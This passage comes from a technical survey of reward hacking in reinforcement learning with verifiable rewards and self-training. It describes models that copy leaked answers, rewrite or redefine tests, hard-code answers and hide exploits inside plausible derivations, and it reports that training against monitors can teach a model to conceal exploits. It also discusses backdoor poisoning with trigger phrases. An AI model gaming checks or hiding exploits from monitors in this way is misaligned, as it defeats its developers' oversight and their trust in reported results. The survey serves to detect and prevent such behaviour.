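The rise to 0.95 is realistic, since a similar rate came close to 1 within about 50 steps in the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues. Forward correction doesn't use a false-positive rate that could become outdated, but it also fails, because the difference in average weight between good and bad traces is still $J$. Since $J$ is now negative, bad traces get more weight on average.

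Updating the rates wouldn't fix backward correction either. With $\rho^+=0.95$ and $J=-0.05$, the formula gives a reward of −1 for an accepted trace and +19 for a rejected one. The average reward is again 1 for good traces and 0 for bad ones. But the model could get 19 by writing anything that the verifier rejects, such as an obviously wrong answer. It would soon learn to do this, and the rates would change again. An estimate of $J$ near or below zero is therefore more useful as a reason to stop training than as an input to the correction.

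### The cost of fresher estimates

Re-estimation requires trusted labels for traces from the current model. El Mansouri and colleagues give a bound on how many. To estimate $J$ within a relative error $\delta$, with probability at least $1-\eta$, it is enough to label

$$m=\frac{2}{\delta^2J^2}\ln\frac4\eta$$

good traces and as many bad ones. For $J=0.88$, an error of 10% and a probability of 95%, this is 1,132 of each. The bound is conservative because it holds for any error rates. A standard normal approximation for rates of 0.02 and 0.10 gives about 55 of each, though it is crude for rates this small.

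In a run the size of the arithmetic experiments, with 500 steps and 256 traces per step, re-estimating every ten steps would take about 5,500 labels by the approximation, or 4% of the 128,000 traces. The conservative bound would require about 113,000 labels, nearly one per trace. A warning system needs fewer labels because large changes are easy to detect. Among 50 bad traces, the verifier would accept about one at the original rate and 47 or 48 at the final rate.

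These labels must come from a check that detects the exploit. El Mansouri and colleagues' calibration counts a trace as good if its final answer is correct, so the estimated false-positive rate would stay low even if every trace copied a leaked answer. Their artificially altered answers also can't reveal a new exploit that emerges during training. For leaked answers and guesses, someone has to judge the reasoning, which takes far more work than comparing two numbers.

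Separate noise rates for each prompt would better account for wrong answer keys and differences in difficulty. El Mansouri and colleagues' theory allows for separate rates, but their experiments use one pair of rates for all prompts. At 110 labels per prompt, 1,000 prompts would need 110,000 labels. If the model writes eight traces per prompt, labelling all 8,000 would reveal their true rewards and make correction unnecessary. One trusted answer per problem is enough to replace a wrong key, and Online Label Refinement tries to replace wrong keys without trusted answers.

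Estimating rates for groups of similar prompts takes less work. In the earlier example of 1,000 prompts, the verifier accepted 30 of 280 bad traces overall, or 11%, but one in six on the hard prompts and none on the easy ones. Two pairs of rates would capture that difference and take about twice as much work to estimate as one. But the extra pair would only change how strongly training responds to each group. On any one prompt, an accepted exploit and an accepted honest solution would still earn the same reward, because the correction depends only on the verdict and the rates for that prompt.

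In rejection fine-tuning, which keeps only accepted traces, the correction has even less effect. With the rates from the stale-estimate example, every kept trace would get the weight 1.11, which is the same as training with a slightly higher learning rate. Two accepted traces would get different weights only if the false-positive rate depended on the trace itself, and estimating such a rate amounts to detecting exploits.

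## Selecting traces by gradients, counterfactual tests and monitors

To detect exploits, a pipeline needs a signal that differs between two accepted traces for the same prompt. The loss is one such signal, but small-loss selection keeps habitual exploits and drops unusual honest solutions. Several recent methods instead select examples using evidence about how the model reached its answer. Each also needs information from outside the dataset, such as the location of a leak or a few inspected traces.

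### Changing the leaked answer

The counterfactual test described earlier, which replaces a leaked answer with a wrong one, gives the most direct evidence of copying. It can detect a copied answer even when the derivation looks plausible.

The test runs the model again and produces a new trace, so the label can be wrong by chance. Suppose a model ignores the leak and solves a problem honestly in 70% of its attempts. An honest trace that passed the first time then has a 30% chance of being labeled an exploit. Labeling a trace an exploit only if three reruns all fail lowers this risk to 2.7%, but it takes three times as many runs and misses more exploits if the model copies only some of the time.

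A developer who can run this test knows where the leak is and could instead remove it from the prompts, which takes less work and prevents the exploit. The test is therefore most useful on a small sample, to check another filter or provide labels for one. If the fault is in the verifier, the equivalent test is to score the same trace with a stricter verifier, which doesn't require a second run.

### Answering before the reasoning is complete

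In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) look for exploits without knowing where the loophole is. They assume that exploiting a loophole takes less work than solving the problem. Their method, TRACE, cuts the model's reasoning off at several points, forces an answer each time, and measures how often the answer passes the verifier. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of pass rate plotted against the share of reasoning kept. The invented numbers below show the calculation for two traces.

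| Share of reasoning available | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | TRACE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derived answer | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Copied answer | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |

A model that copies can give the answer almost immediately, so its score is high even if it then writes a long derivation. TRACE flags a trace if its score exceeds the model's average score before reinforcement learning. The method doesn't need labelled traces, but the starting model must not already use the exploit.

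The experiments used F1, which combines the share of flagged traces that are exploits with the share of exploits that are flagged, and has a maximum of 1. On mathematics prompts with a leaked answer, TRACE scored close to 1, while a 72-billion-parameter language model that read the traces for signs of cheating scored about 0.7. On programming problems, TRACE scored 0.6 and a smaller text monitor scored below 0.1. TRACE also scored above 0.8 when only about a quarter of the mathematics prompts leaked the answer.

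Text monitors may be weakest when exploits first appear. EleutherAI, a research organisation, fine-tuned a model on examples of exploits and searched its reasoning for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". At an early checkpoint, the reasoning for 62.5% of 56 successful exploits contained no such word, compared with 16.7% of 192 at a later checkpoint. The early exploits looked accidental, because ordinary reasoning ended in exploitative code.

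TRACE suits problems that require long reasoning. If a model can solve an easy problem without writing anything down, even an honest trace gets a high score. Multiple-choice questions are also difficult for TRACE, because the model can guess first and write the reasoning afterwards.

TRACE scores can also help find the loophole. Wang and colleagues sorted traces into two groups by score and gave both groups to a language model, which correctly identified the problem number in the prompt as the leak. A developer could then fix the prompts instead of filtering traces in every round.

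### Gradient fingerprints

The similar gradients that can make a shared exploit easy to learn should also make its traces easier to group together. A gradient carries more information than the loss, which is only one number. Wang and colleagues, who ran the leaked-answer experiments described at the start, use gradients in a method called GRIFT:

1. Choose the five layers of the model where the internal activations change most from the layer before.
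2. Attach small sets of extra parameters $\phi$, called adapters, to those layers and compute the gradient of the trace's loss for the adapters alone, $g=-\nabla_\phi\log\pi(a\mid x)$.
3. Multiply $g$ by a fixed random matrix $M$, which compresses it to 1,024 numbers while roughly preserving distances, and scale the result to length one. The fingerprint is $Mg/\lVert Mg\rVert$.
4. Sort the fingerprints into two clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre.
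5. Inspect the 16 traces closest to each centre. The cluster with more genuine solutions is the honest one.

Each trace then gets an exploit score

$$S=\frac{e^{-d^-}}{e^{-d^+}+e^{-d^-}},$$

where $d^+$ and $d^-$ are its squared distances from the centres of the honest and exploit clusters. With distances of 0.8 and 0.4, for example, the score is 0.60. Using only five layers made the method 3.6 times as fast as using all of them, and in one test raised F1 from 0.79 to 0.83.

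In the experiments, the inspector was a strong language model that did not know what the loophole was. It was too lenient on programming problems, where it judged at least 94% of the inspected traces from the honest cluster to be genuine, while counterfactual tests put the share of genuine solutions in that cluster at 55% to 59%. The tests found only about 9% genuine solutions in the other cluster, so the inspector had still picked the right one. But a pipeline that kept the whole honest cluster would have a high contamination rate, which would not be detectable from the inspector's verdicts.

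GRIFT did best early in training. On mathematics with leaked answers, its F1 was 0.77 after five steps and 0.76 after ten, while TRACE reached at most 0.53 in the early steps. The much better results in TRACE's own paper come from later checkpoints, after the exploit had raised the model's reward above that of a model trained without leaks.

Trace length alone doesn't explain the clusters. After five steps the exploit traces averaged 1,538 characters and the honest ones 1,461, and after ten steps the honest ones were slightly longer. Unlike the 40-token copy in the earlier example, these exploit traces contained full derivations that concealed the copied answers. Gradient size didn't separate the two groups either. Clustering the model's activations instead of its gradients gave an F1 of about 0.65, so the gradients seem to add information.

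Wang and colleagues then used GRIFT to filter traces for rejection fine-tuning. They stopped RLVR before exploits dominated, sampled new traces from that checkpoint and kept those with correct answers. They fine-tuned on a subset of these, chosen at random, by TRACE or by GRIFT. True accuracy counts only answers that pass the counterfactual test. All figures are percentages for a 3-billion-parameter model.

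| Training | Mathematics, true accuracy | Mathematics, accuracy with leak | Code, true accuracy | Code, accuracy with leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR without leaks | 48.4 | | 36.5 | |
| RLVR with leaks, no filter | 5.7 | 67.9 | 16.2 | 81.9 |
| Starting checkpoint | 30.5 | 42.0 | 19.6 | 49.5 |
| Fine-tuning, random selection | 32.0 | 45.8 | 15.9 | 54.6 |
| Fine-tuning, TRACE | 35.0 | 47.1 | 15.4 | 67.2 |
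| Fine-tuning, GRIFT | 37.1 | 45.7 | 23.3 | 32.8 |

On mathematics, GRIFT closed a little over a third of the gap between the starting checkpoint and training without leaks. On code, GRIFT was the only filter that improved the model, while fine-tuning on traces selected at random or by TRACE made it worse.

By the counterfactual test, about 12% of the mathematics traces that GRIFT selected were still exploits, compared with about 29% of those that TRACE selected. The test sets were also small. GRIFT's 2.1-point lead over TRACE on mathematics amounts to about nine of 440 problems, which could be due to chance. Its 7.4-point lead over random selection on code is more convincing, at 20 of 271 problems.

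AR-LSAT, a set of multiple-choice logic questions, has a different exploit: a model can earn reward by guessing. Continuing RLVR lowered accuracy from 45.6% to 44.3%. Fine-tuning raised accuracy to 48.3% with random selection, 50.4% with TRACE and 53.5% with GRIFT. The test set has only 230 questions, so GRIFT's lead over TRACE is about seven questions.

The method fails once exploits make up more than about 90% of the traces. On mathematics, exploits reached 92% after 20 steps, and F1 fell to 0.16. K-means tends to form clusters of similar size. If it split 920 exploits and 80 honest traces into two halves, even a half that contained every honest trace would be 84% exploits. If exploits were very rare, the clusters might instead separate geometry from algebra. Inspecting the clusters would reveal this, because both would look mostly honest.

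### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. In the simplest case, it computes a weighted sum of them, with weights learned from labelled examples. Running a probe takes much less compute than having a second language model read every trace, and it may detect exploits earlier. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports that signs of an exploit often appear in the activations before they appear in the output, although it used only one benchmark and a few model families.

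Some warning signs appear before exploits become common. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained coding models on tests with known loopholes. At each checkpoint they asked the model whether each of a fixed set of solutions was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and why. The model became better at reasoning about exploits before it used them often, and checkpoints where this ability was high but exploits were still rare were followed by checkpoints with many exploits. Linear probes could also detect this ability in the activations. A developer can use these measurements to decide when to start filtering, but not which traces to drop, because they describe the model rather than individual traces.

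Training a probe usually requires examples of the exploit, which a developer may not have until the model has already learned it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, tried to prepare a monitor in advance for models that are repeatedly updated. They had a separate language model write some traces that used an exploit, some that considered it but solved the problem honestly, and some that never considered it. They ran this text through GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that almost never used the exploits, and trained the monitor on the resulting activations.

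The researchers then froze the monitor and applied it to a later version of the model, in which reinforcement learning had made exploits frequent. Given one token from an exploit passage and one from an ordinary passage, the monitor scored the exploit token higher 99.5% of the time. Among 553 responses, it flagged every one that they had labelled as an exploit, plus 14 others. Ten of those 14 contained passages related to exploits, such as a plan to use one in a response that ended before it reached any code.

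The 99.5% figure excludes passages that only consider an exploit, which are among the hardest to classify. The monitor also needs a list of likely exploits in advance. This experiment covered three known ways to fool the test program, so it doesn't show that the monitor would catch an exploit nobody had thought of.

Activations may also be less informative about leaked answers than about test tampering. In the GRIFT experiments on mathematics, a linear classifier trained on activations reached an F1 of only about 0.5. This may be because a model that tampers with tests has to write the exploit into its code, while a model that copies a leaked answer can write an ordinary derivation around it.

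### Dropping flagged traces or penalizing them

Rejection fine-tuning can only drop a flagged trace, but RLVR can also penalize it. The table illustrates the difference for a GRPO group of one honest pass, one exploit that passes and two failed attempts. It gives the training signal for each trace if the monitor flags the exploit.

| Treatment of the exploit | Honest pass | Exploit | Each failed attempt |
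|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Drop it before computing the signals | +1.41 | 0 | −0.71 |
| Set its reward and its signal to zero | +1.73 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Penalty equal to the reward | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Penalty of twice the reward | +1.41 | −1.41 | 0 |

*Drop the Act* (2026) uses the rule in the third row to filter out correct traces when a frozen probe classifies their reasoning as written for show. Only the penalties train the model directly against the exploit. If the exploit is the only trace that passes on a hard prompt, even a penalty equal to the reward has no effect, because it makes all four rewards zero. A larger penalty would make the exploit less probable but would also do more damage when the monitor flags an honest solution.

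A benchmark from December 2025 compared dropping and penalizing on LeetCode programming problems, with three runs per setting. The model, Qwen3-4B, could earn full reward by redefining the function that runs the tests. Without intervention, it did so in 79% of its answers after training.

With a perfect monitor, penalizing flagged solutions reduced exploits to about 0%, and dropping them reduced exploits to 0.9%. The monitor flagged only failed solutions, so when dropping was the only intervention, the model kept redefining the function because it could still earn reward for doing so alongside a correct solution.

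The difference between dropping and penalizing flagged traces was larger with imperfect monitors. A probe was about 80% accurate during training. One of three runs learned the exploit when the traces it flagged were dropped, and none did when they were penalized. A language-model judge identified exploits with 67% accuracy before training but only about 50% during it, and two of the three runs that dropped the traces it flagged learned the exploit. Across all monitors, exploits exceeded 20% of answers in four runs with dropping and one with penalties. But dropping did less damage to coding ability, with scores 2.3 points higher at the same monitor accuracy.

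Dropping flagged traces can fail even when a monitor catches most exploits. Suppose 160 of 256 traces use the exploit and ten others solve their problem honestly. A monitor that catches 90% of the exploits and never flags an honest trace still misses 16 exploits, which make up 62% of the 26 accepted traces.

When exploits are penalized, an imperfect monitor can also leave them with a higher average reward than honest attempts. In the LeetCode environment, a program gets 0.5 for running and another 3 for passing the tests. With a penalty of 3 and a monitor that is wrong 10% of the time, an exploit gets $0.9\times0.5+0.1\times3.5=0.8$ on average. An honest attempt with solve rate $s$ gets $0.5+3s-0.3$, where 0.3 is the average penalty from false alarms. The exploit therefore has the higher average reward on problems that the model solves less than 20% of the time. This fits a result in *Designing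 Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026). Without a monitor, all ten runs on hard problems learned the exploit, but only six of ten did when the training set included easier problems.

Wong and colleagues repeated the LeetCode experiments with ten runs per setting and twice as many training steps. Most runs still learned the exploit when the penalties came from a language-model judge or from a probe trained on other kinds of data. Simulated monitors with random errors and an accuracy of 70% or 90% were at least as effective at preventing this, even though the real monitors were at least as accurate before training. As with verifiers, a model can learn to exploit systematic errors but not random ones. Training against a monitor can therefore teach a model to conceal an exploit instead of giving it up.

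The probe probably succeeded in the 2025 benchmark because its training data included exploits of the same loophole. Wong and colleagues also found that a probe trained on such exploits suppressed them. Accuracy before training was also a poor guide for choosing a judge. Four judges scored about the same on a fixed set of examples, but the trained model solved 19.4% of test problems with one and 12.7% with another.

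Dropping exploiting traces can fail even when the pipeline detects every exploit. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic game in which it could open a forbidden file containing the target number. Ordinary GRPO raised the share of traces in which the model opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Removing all such traces before computing the training signals prevented this rise in only one of three runs. Subtracting a probe's score from the reward nearly eliminated the exploit, and the model solved 96% to 98% of the problems without opening the file.

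Some of those solutions may not be what a designer wants. The target was always the lowest number in the range given in the prompt, so the model could learn this pattern instead of searching the range. The penalty stopped one exploit in the experiment, but the model may have replaced it with a more acceptable shortcut.

A probe's accuracy also depends on how training uses its score. When Fel and colleagues let gradients flow through the score, which trains the model's activations directly to lower it, the probe's accuracy fell from 98% to 57%. It stayed at 87% to 90% when they used the score only in the reward. In both cases a newly trained linear probe reached at least 97%, so developers can restore detection by retraining the probe on new labelled examples. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also used their monitor only to adjust rewards, and exploits stayed near zero for 720 steps in all three runs.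 An ordinary linear probe suppressed exploits about as well as their monitor.

### A little trusted inspection

These filters have the same basic design as small-loss selection, but rank traces by a score other than loss. They can also fail similarly, since a filter that works in one round may stop working after the model changes.

DivideMix assumes which cluster is clean. GRIFT mainly adds a small amount of trusted information about how the model reached its answers, from an inspector who decides which cluster is clean. After ten steps of the mathematics experiment, counterfactual tests found that 82% of solutions in one cluster were genuine, compared with 34% in the other. Random samples of 16 solutions from each such cluster would contain about 13 and five genuine ones, and the chance of ranking the clusters in the wrong order would be well below 1%.

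Previous work on noisy-label learning also used trusted labels, but GRIFT needs only 32 inspected traces per checkpoint, compared with about 110 for each noise-rate estimate in the earlier example. The inspector only has to decide which of two clusters is more honest, not measure an error rate. As with those estimates, the labels must describe the reasoning, because an inspector who checked only the final answers would find both clusters equally good.

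## What remains after filtering: small contamination, repeated rounds and clean-looking traces

A filter that catches most exploits still leaves some in the training set, and these can do far more damage than random label noise at the same rate. By the standard bound given earlier, if 1.2% of labels flip at random, a learner needs only about 5% more examples than it would with clean labels.

### A training set that was 98.8% honest

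In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task where both the proxy reward and the true reward are easy to compute exactly. The model gets several numbers and must combine them with basic arithmetic to reach a target. It receives one file for its solution and another containing the test, and it returns edited versions of both. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes. The true reward is 1 only if the expression reaches the original target with the original numbers. A model can therefore earn the proxy reward by rewriting the test, or by changing the numbers or the target.

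Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 traces from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and kept the 15,599 that earned the proxy reward. About 190 of these (1.2%) were exploits. The researchers fine-tuned smaller models on the kept traces and then trained those models with RLVR on the proxy reward. This is distillation rather than self-training because the traces came from another model, but the selection step is the same as in rejection fine-tuning.

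The 1.2% figure is misleading because o4-mini cheated when it could not find a solution. Traces in which it admitted failure earned no proxy reward, so the filter removed them all. If o4-mini cheated only when stuck, then every kept trace in which it gave up on the problem was an exploit, and the contamination rate among the kept traces where it was stuck was close to 100%.

When Khalifa and colleagues applied RLVR directly, without fine-tuning first, six of eight models never learned to exploit and got better at the task. Several of the six did learn to exploit when they were first fine-tuned on the contaminated traces. They hardly exploited right after fine-tuning, so a test at that point would have found little. Within 100 steps of RLVR they began to exploit, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80% to 90%. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct exploited on 96.3% of problems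 when it always chose the most likely next token, and on 85.0% with ordinary sampling. Its true reward fell as exploits spread, so exploits were replacing honest solutions it had been able to find.

Other models were more resistant. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero throughout, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in earlier training may be the reason, but did not test this.

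The few exploits in the training set also seem to have determined which exploit the models used. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test, as o4-mini had. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had discovered an exploit through RLVR alone, changed the target instead. For example, given the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and a target of 57, it calculated 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 = 175 and set the target to 175.

### Transfer to other tasks

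Khalifa and colleagues then tested the models on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, showing them up to three tests per exercise. A language model flagged solutions that hard-coded answers to those tests. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the flagged share rose from 3% for the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 38% after fine-tuning and RLVR. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it rose from 4% to 41%. For Qwen3-8B, it was still 3% after fine-tuning but reached 17% after RLVR. On harder LeetCode problems, the final share was 10% to 14% across the three models.

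The models had learned to override a test in training and then hard-coded answers on HumanEval, so Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had acquired a general disposition to exploit. But the HumanEval prompts used the same two-file format as the training task and told the models that only a passing test would earn reward, so the results don't show how often the models would exploit when given an ordinary coding request.

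In an earlier experiment with a setup closer to self-training, reward exploitation transferred to new kinds of task. In each of 15 rounds, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote five answers per prompt for four kinds of task with flawed rewards, then was fine-tuned on the highest-scoring answers. Nobody supplied examples of exploits. On four other kinds of task, exploitation became 2.6 times as frequent on average, although the increases ranged from 1 to 19 percentage points. The model also reasoned more often about how its answers would be evaluated.

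### The share of exploits or their number

To measure the effect of contamination, Khalifa and colleagues built training sets of 2,000 traces, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were exploits, and again applied RLVR after fine-tuning. These are the approximate exploit rates the models reached.

| Model | 5% exploits | 10% or 20% exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80%, but later | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |
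| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |

They attribute the differences to the share of exploits and contrast this with research on backdoors, where the number of bad examples matters more. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents were not enough. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also made little difference.

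The comparison at fixed size can't separate the effect of the exploits' share from that of their number, because 5%, 10% and 20% of 2,000 traces are also 100, 200 and 400 exploits. Llama-3.2-3B provides better evidence, since it stayed below 20% with about 190 exploits among 15,599 traces but reached about 80% with only 100 among 2,000. Fewer exploits did more harm when mixed with fewer honest traces. However, the two runs also differed in the total amount of fine-tuning, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of share either.

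Smaller model size, the reason Khalifa and colleagues suggest, is unlikely to fully explain why their models needed a higher concentration, since the smallest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned was a fifth the size of Llama-3.2-3B. A more plausible reason is that a trigger phrase never appears in clean text, so training on clean text has little effect on how the model responds to it. Honest solutions, by contrast, teach the model a different response to the same kind of prompt as the exploit. They also make the model better at the task, so it has less to gain from cheating. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct exploited on about 60% of problems after RLVR alone, more than it did after fine-tuning on any of the contaminated sets in the table.

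If this explanation is right, honest traces dilute an exploit that competes with them directly, but not one that depends on a cue they lack. A leaked answer that appears in only a few prompts would be more like a trigger phrase. Being stuck on a problem would also be like a trigger phrase if the filter has removed every honest trace that ends in failure.

### Growth over repeated rounds

Self-training repeats the selection step, so a small contamination rate can compound. Let $c$ be the share of exploits among the kept traces, and suppose that the fine-tuned model uses the exploit in the same share of its next attempts. If exploits pass with probability $a$ and honest attempts with probability $s$, the odds of exploit to honest traces in the next training set are

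$$\frac{c'}{1-c'}=\frac{a}{s}\cdot\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

If exploits always pass the filter and honest attempts pass half the time, the ratio of exploits to honest traces doubles every round. Starting from the 1.2% in Countdown-Code, exploits would outnumber honest traces after seven rounds.

| Further rounds | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of exploits | 1.2% | 2.4% | 8.9% | 28% | 61% | 93% |

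The calculation assumes that fine-tuning reproduces the kept mixture exactly, that the exploit works on every problem, and that nobody repairs the verifier or removes exploits. It also assumes that the model gets no better at honest solutions, although self-training is meant to improve them. Under these assumptions, it would take 42 rounds for exploits to outnumber honest traces on problems with a 90% solve rate, but only two rounds on problems with a 10% solve rate.

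A filter that removes a share $d$ of the exploits and no honest traces multiplies the odds by $a(1-d)/s$ instead. For exploits that always pass, the odds shrink only if $d$ is greater than $1-s$. The filter must catch more than 50% of the exploits on problems with a solve rate of 50%, and more than 90% on problems with a solve rate of 10%. A filter that catches 90% would cut the odds to a fifth each round at a solve rate of 50%, but the odds would still double each round at a solve rate of 5%.

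Random errors have the opposite effect. A bad trace then passes with probability $\rho^+$ and a good one with probability $1-\rho^-$, so each round multiplies the odds of bad to good traces by

$$\frac{\rho^+}{1-\rho^-},$$

which is below 1 whenever $J$ is positive. With $\rho^+=0.2$ and $\rho^-=0.1$, a model that starts with 50% bad traces would have 18% after one round, 5% after two and 1% after three. This calculation is more optimistic about learning, because it assumes that a model trained on good traces goes on to produce good ones. If honest attempts in the exploit calculation also always succeeded, the share of exploits would stay at 1.2%.

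$J$ would give little warning of the exploit's growth. When 1.2% of attempts are exploits, most bad traces are honest failures, so the verifier accepts only about 2% of bad traces and $J$ is about 0.98. When 61% of attempts are exploits, $J$ is still 0.24. Rad and colleagues' rule that bad traces die out when $J$ is positive fails here because the verifier accepts exploits but rejects honest failures.

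### When the odds fail to compound

The calculation above doesn't apply to the false positives in Zhang's leaky tests, which did not grow during training. A wrong program that passes the tests for one exercise gets no reward on the next, so only an exploit that works on many problems can compound in this way.

Even for such exploits, the starting rate is a poor guide to when they become dominant. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 RLVR runs on programming problems with two known loopholes and defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the traces were exploits. Some models that exploited more often before training reached onset later than models that had rarely exploited. Onset also varied between repeated runs with identical settings.

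More attempts per prompt could make the onset earlier, probably because the model was more likely to find a rare exploit. Training on easy problems first also tended to make it earlier. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because the hard problems are left together at the end, where few genuine solutions compete with the exploits. This explanation fits the role of the solve rate in the growth formula. In one of their environments, programs that were merely wrong were fairly common at first and hard-coded answers were much rarer, but the hard-coded answers eventually dominated.

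Deng and colleagues built a simulator that, unlike the simple doubling model, estimates how an exploit on one prompt changes behaviour on others. After fitting it to ten runs of a 600-million-parameter model, they predicted the median onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under new settings. The average error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs with the target settings. They also used the simulator to choose four orderings of the training problems, which in real runs delayed the onset by an average of 97% compared with four standard orderings. The delay gives developers more useful training before they have to stop, but it doesn't remove the loophole.

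### Removing every exploit beforehand

Khalifa and colleagues compared several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the most susceptible model in their study. Every remedy kept exploits below 20%, but their effects on honest performance differed.

| Remedy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Remove all exploit traces before fine-tuning | About 0.78, the highest |
| Penalize exploits during RLVR | Recovers and keeps improving |
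| Ask for the exploit in training prompts only | Falls early, then partly recovers |
| Forbid changes to the test, mild wording | About 0.40 |
| Forbid changes to the test, strict wording | Falls to zero |

Removing about 190 traces kept exploits near zero throughout RLVR, even though the verifier could still be exploited. This is strong evidence for filtering, but it depended on two favourable conditions. Khalifa and colleagues could compute the true reward exactly, so their filter missed nothing, unlike the detectors in the previous section. They also tested it on a model that hadn't learned to exploit through RLVR alone. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had discovered exploits without any demonstrations, and a clean training set might not have stopped them from doing so.

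Penalties require less information. In this environment a model can exploit only by changing parts of the files that it should leave alone, so simply comparing the files detects the exploit. The penalties reduced the reward for an exploit from 1 to 0.75, 0.50 or 0.25, and larger penalties worked better. Even at 0.25, an exploit yields a higher average reward than an honest attempt on any problem that the model solves less than a quarter of the time. Stronger penalties also reduced exploitation on HumanEval, from 38% to 15%.

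The third remedy in the table is inoculation prompting, which Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues tested in four settings in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). They added a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, so that the model would learn to do it when asked. In all four settings the model learned less of the behaviour without losing much of the intended ability. Requests that produced more of the behaviour before training were better at preventing the model from learning it. In Countdown-Code, models exploited the loophole on nearly every problem while the prompt described it, and almost never once Khalifa and colleagues removed the description. The early fall in true reward is unsurprising, since a model that exploits the loophole on nearly every problem gets little practice in solving them.

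### Misbehaviour that ordinary tests miss

A low exploit rate on ordinary prompts can be misleading. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether mixing in good data prevents models from becoming broadly harmful after fine-tuning on narrow bad data, such as insecure code. GPT-4o, fine-tuned on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful chat, gave almost no harmful answers to standard questions. But when the prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, which resembles the coding data, 22.3% of its answers were harmful. With other mixtures, as little as 5% insecure code produced some harmful answers under such prompts. Fine-tuning on up to 10,000 good examples after the insecure code didn't remove the behaviour.

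Inoculation prompting had a similar weakness. The training request brought the bad behaviour back, and so did harmless prompts of a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker but still present when the model trained on its own outputs or when the training data included reasoning, which are the usual conditions in self-training.

Dubiński and colleagues examined harmful answers, not exploit rates. Still, a developer who judges a filter by the exploit rate should test the model on prompts that resemble the contaminated training data and on problems it can't solve.

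The harm can go beyond wasted training. In a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, cited by Khalifa and colleagues, Claude models that had learned to exploit coding tasks went on to cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety-related code in unrelated settings. Dubiński and colleagues report that such misbehaviour persisted in some contexts after further training on human feedback. They also report that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in production training.

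### Exploit-free traces that still raise exploitation

All the filters so far accept or reject each trace as a whole. An August 2025 experiment tested whether a training set with no exploits is necessarily safe. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini simple programming tasks whose prompts included test cases, one of them wrong. To pass every test, the model had to special-case the wrong one. They instructed the model in the system prompt to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, and it special-cased the wrong test 28% of the time.

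The researchers sampled ten answers per task, favoured honest ones and discarded any remaining exploits. A language model judged the answers, and the researchers then checked them by hand and removed two or three exploits it had missed. That left 146 honest answers with their reasoning. They fine-tuned the model on these traces without the system prompt that had encouraged exploits. On new tasks of the same kind, the model exploited more often than before. When they kept the system prompt during fine-tuning, the same traces made the model exploit less.

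The final programs did not exploit the tests, but the reasoning before them was often not typical of an honest attempt. The model mentioned the tests in half of the traces, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and noted that one of them was wrong in 20%. In some traces, it considered a special case and then wrote the correct function.

A general result about selection helps explain this. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that if training multiplies the probability of each output by a factor $w$, the average level $T$ of any fixed trait of the outputs changes by

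$$\Delta T=\operatorname{Cov}(w,z),$$

where $z$ measures the trait in a single output. This is the Price equation from evolutionary biology. A trait that earns no reward still becomes more common if it tends to accompany outputs that do. In arithmetic experiments with a small Qwen model, Soubki and colleagues used the equation to estimate how training would change the model's tendency to follow wrong hints, and the estimates closely matched their direct measurements.

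Suppose the exploit-encouraging prompt produces 100 traces, of which 40 contain reasoning about special cases and 20 of those 40 end in an exploit. Discarding the exploits leaves 20 traces with this trait among 80, so its rate falls from 40% to 25%, as the equation predicts. But if the model reasons this way in only 5% of its traces under an ordinary prompt, the trait is still more common in the filtered data than in the model's ordinary output, and training the model to write the kept traces under the ordinary prompt pushes the rate up from 5% towards 25%.

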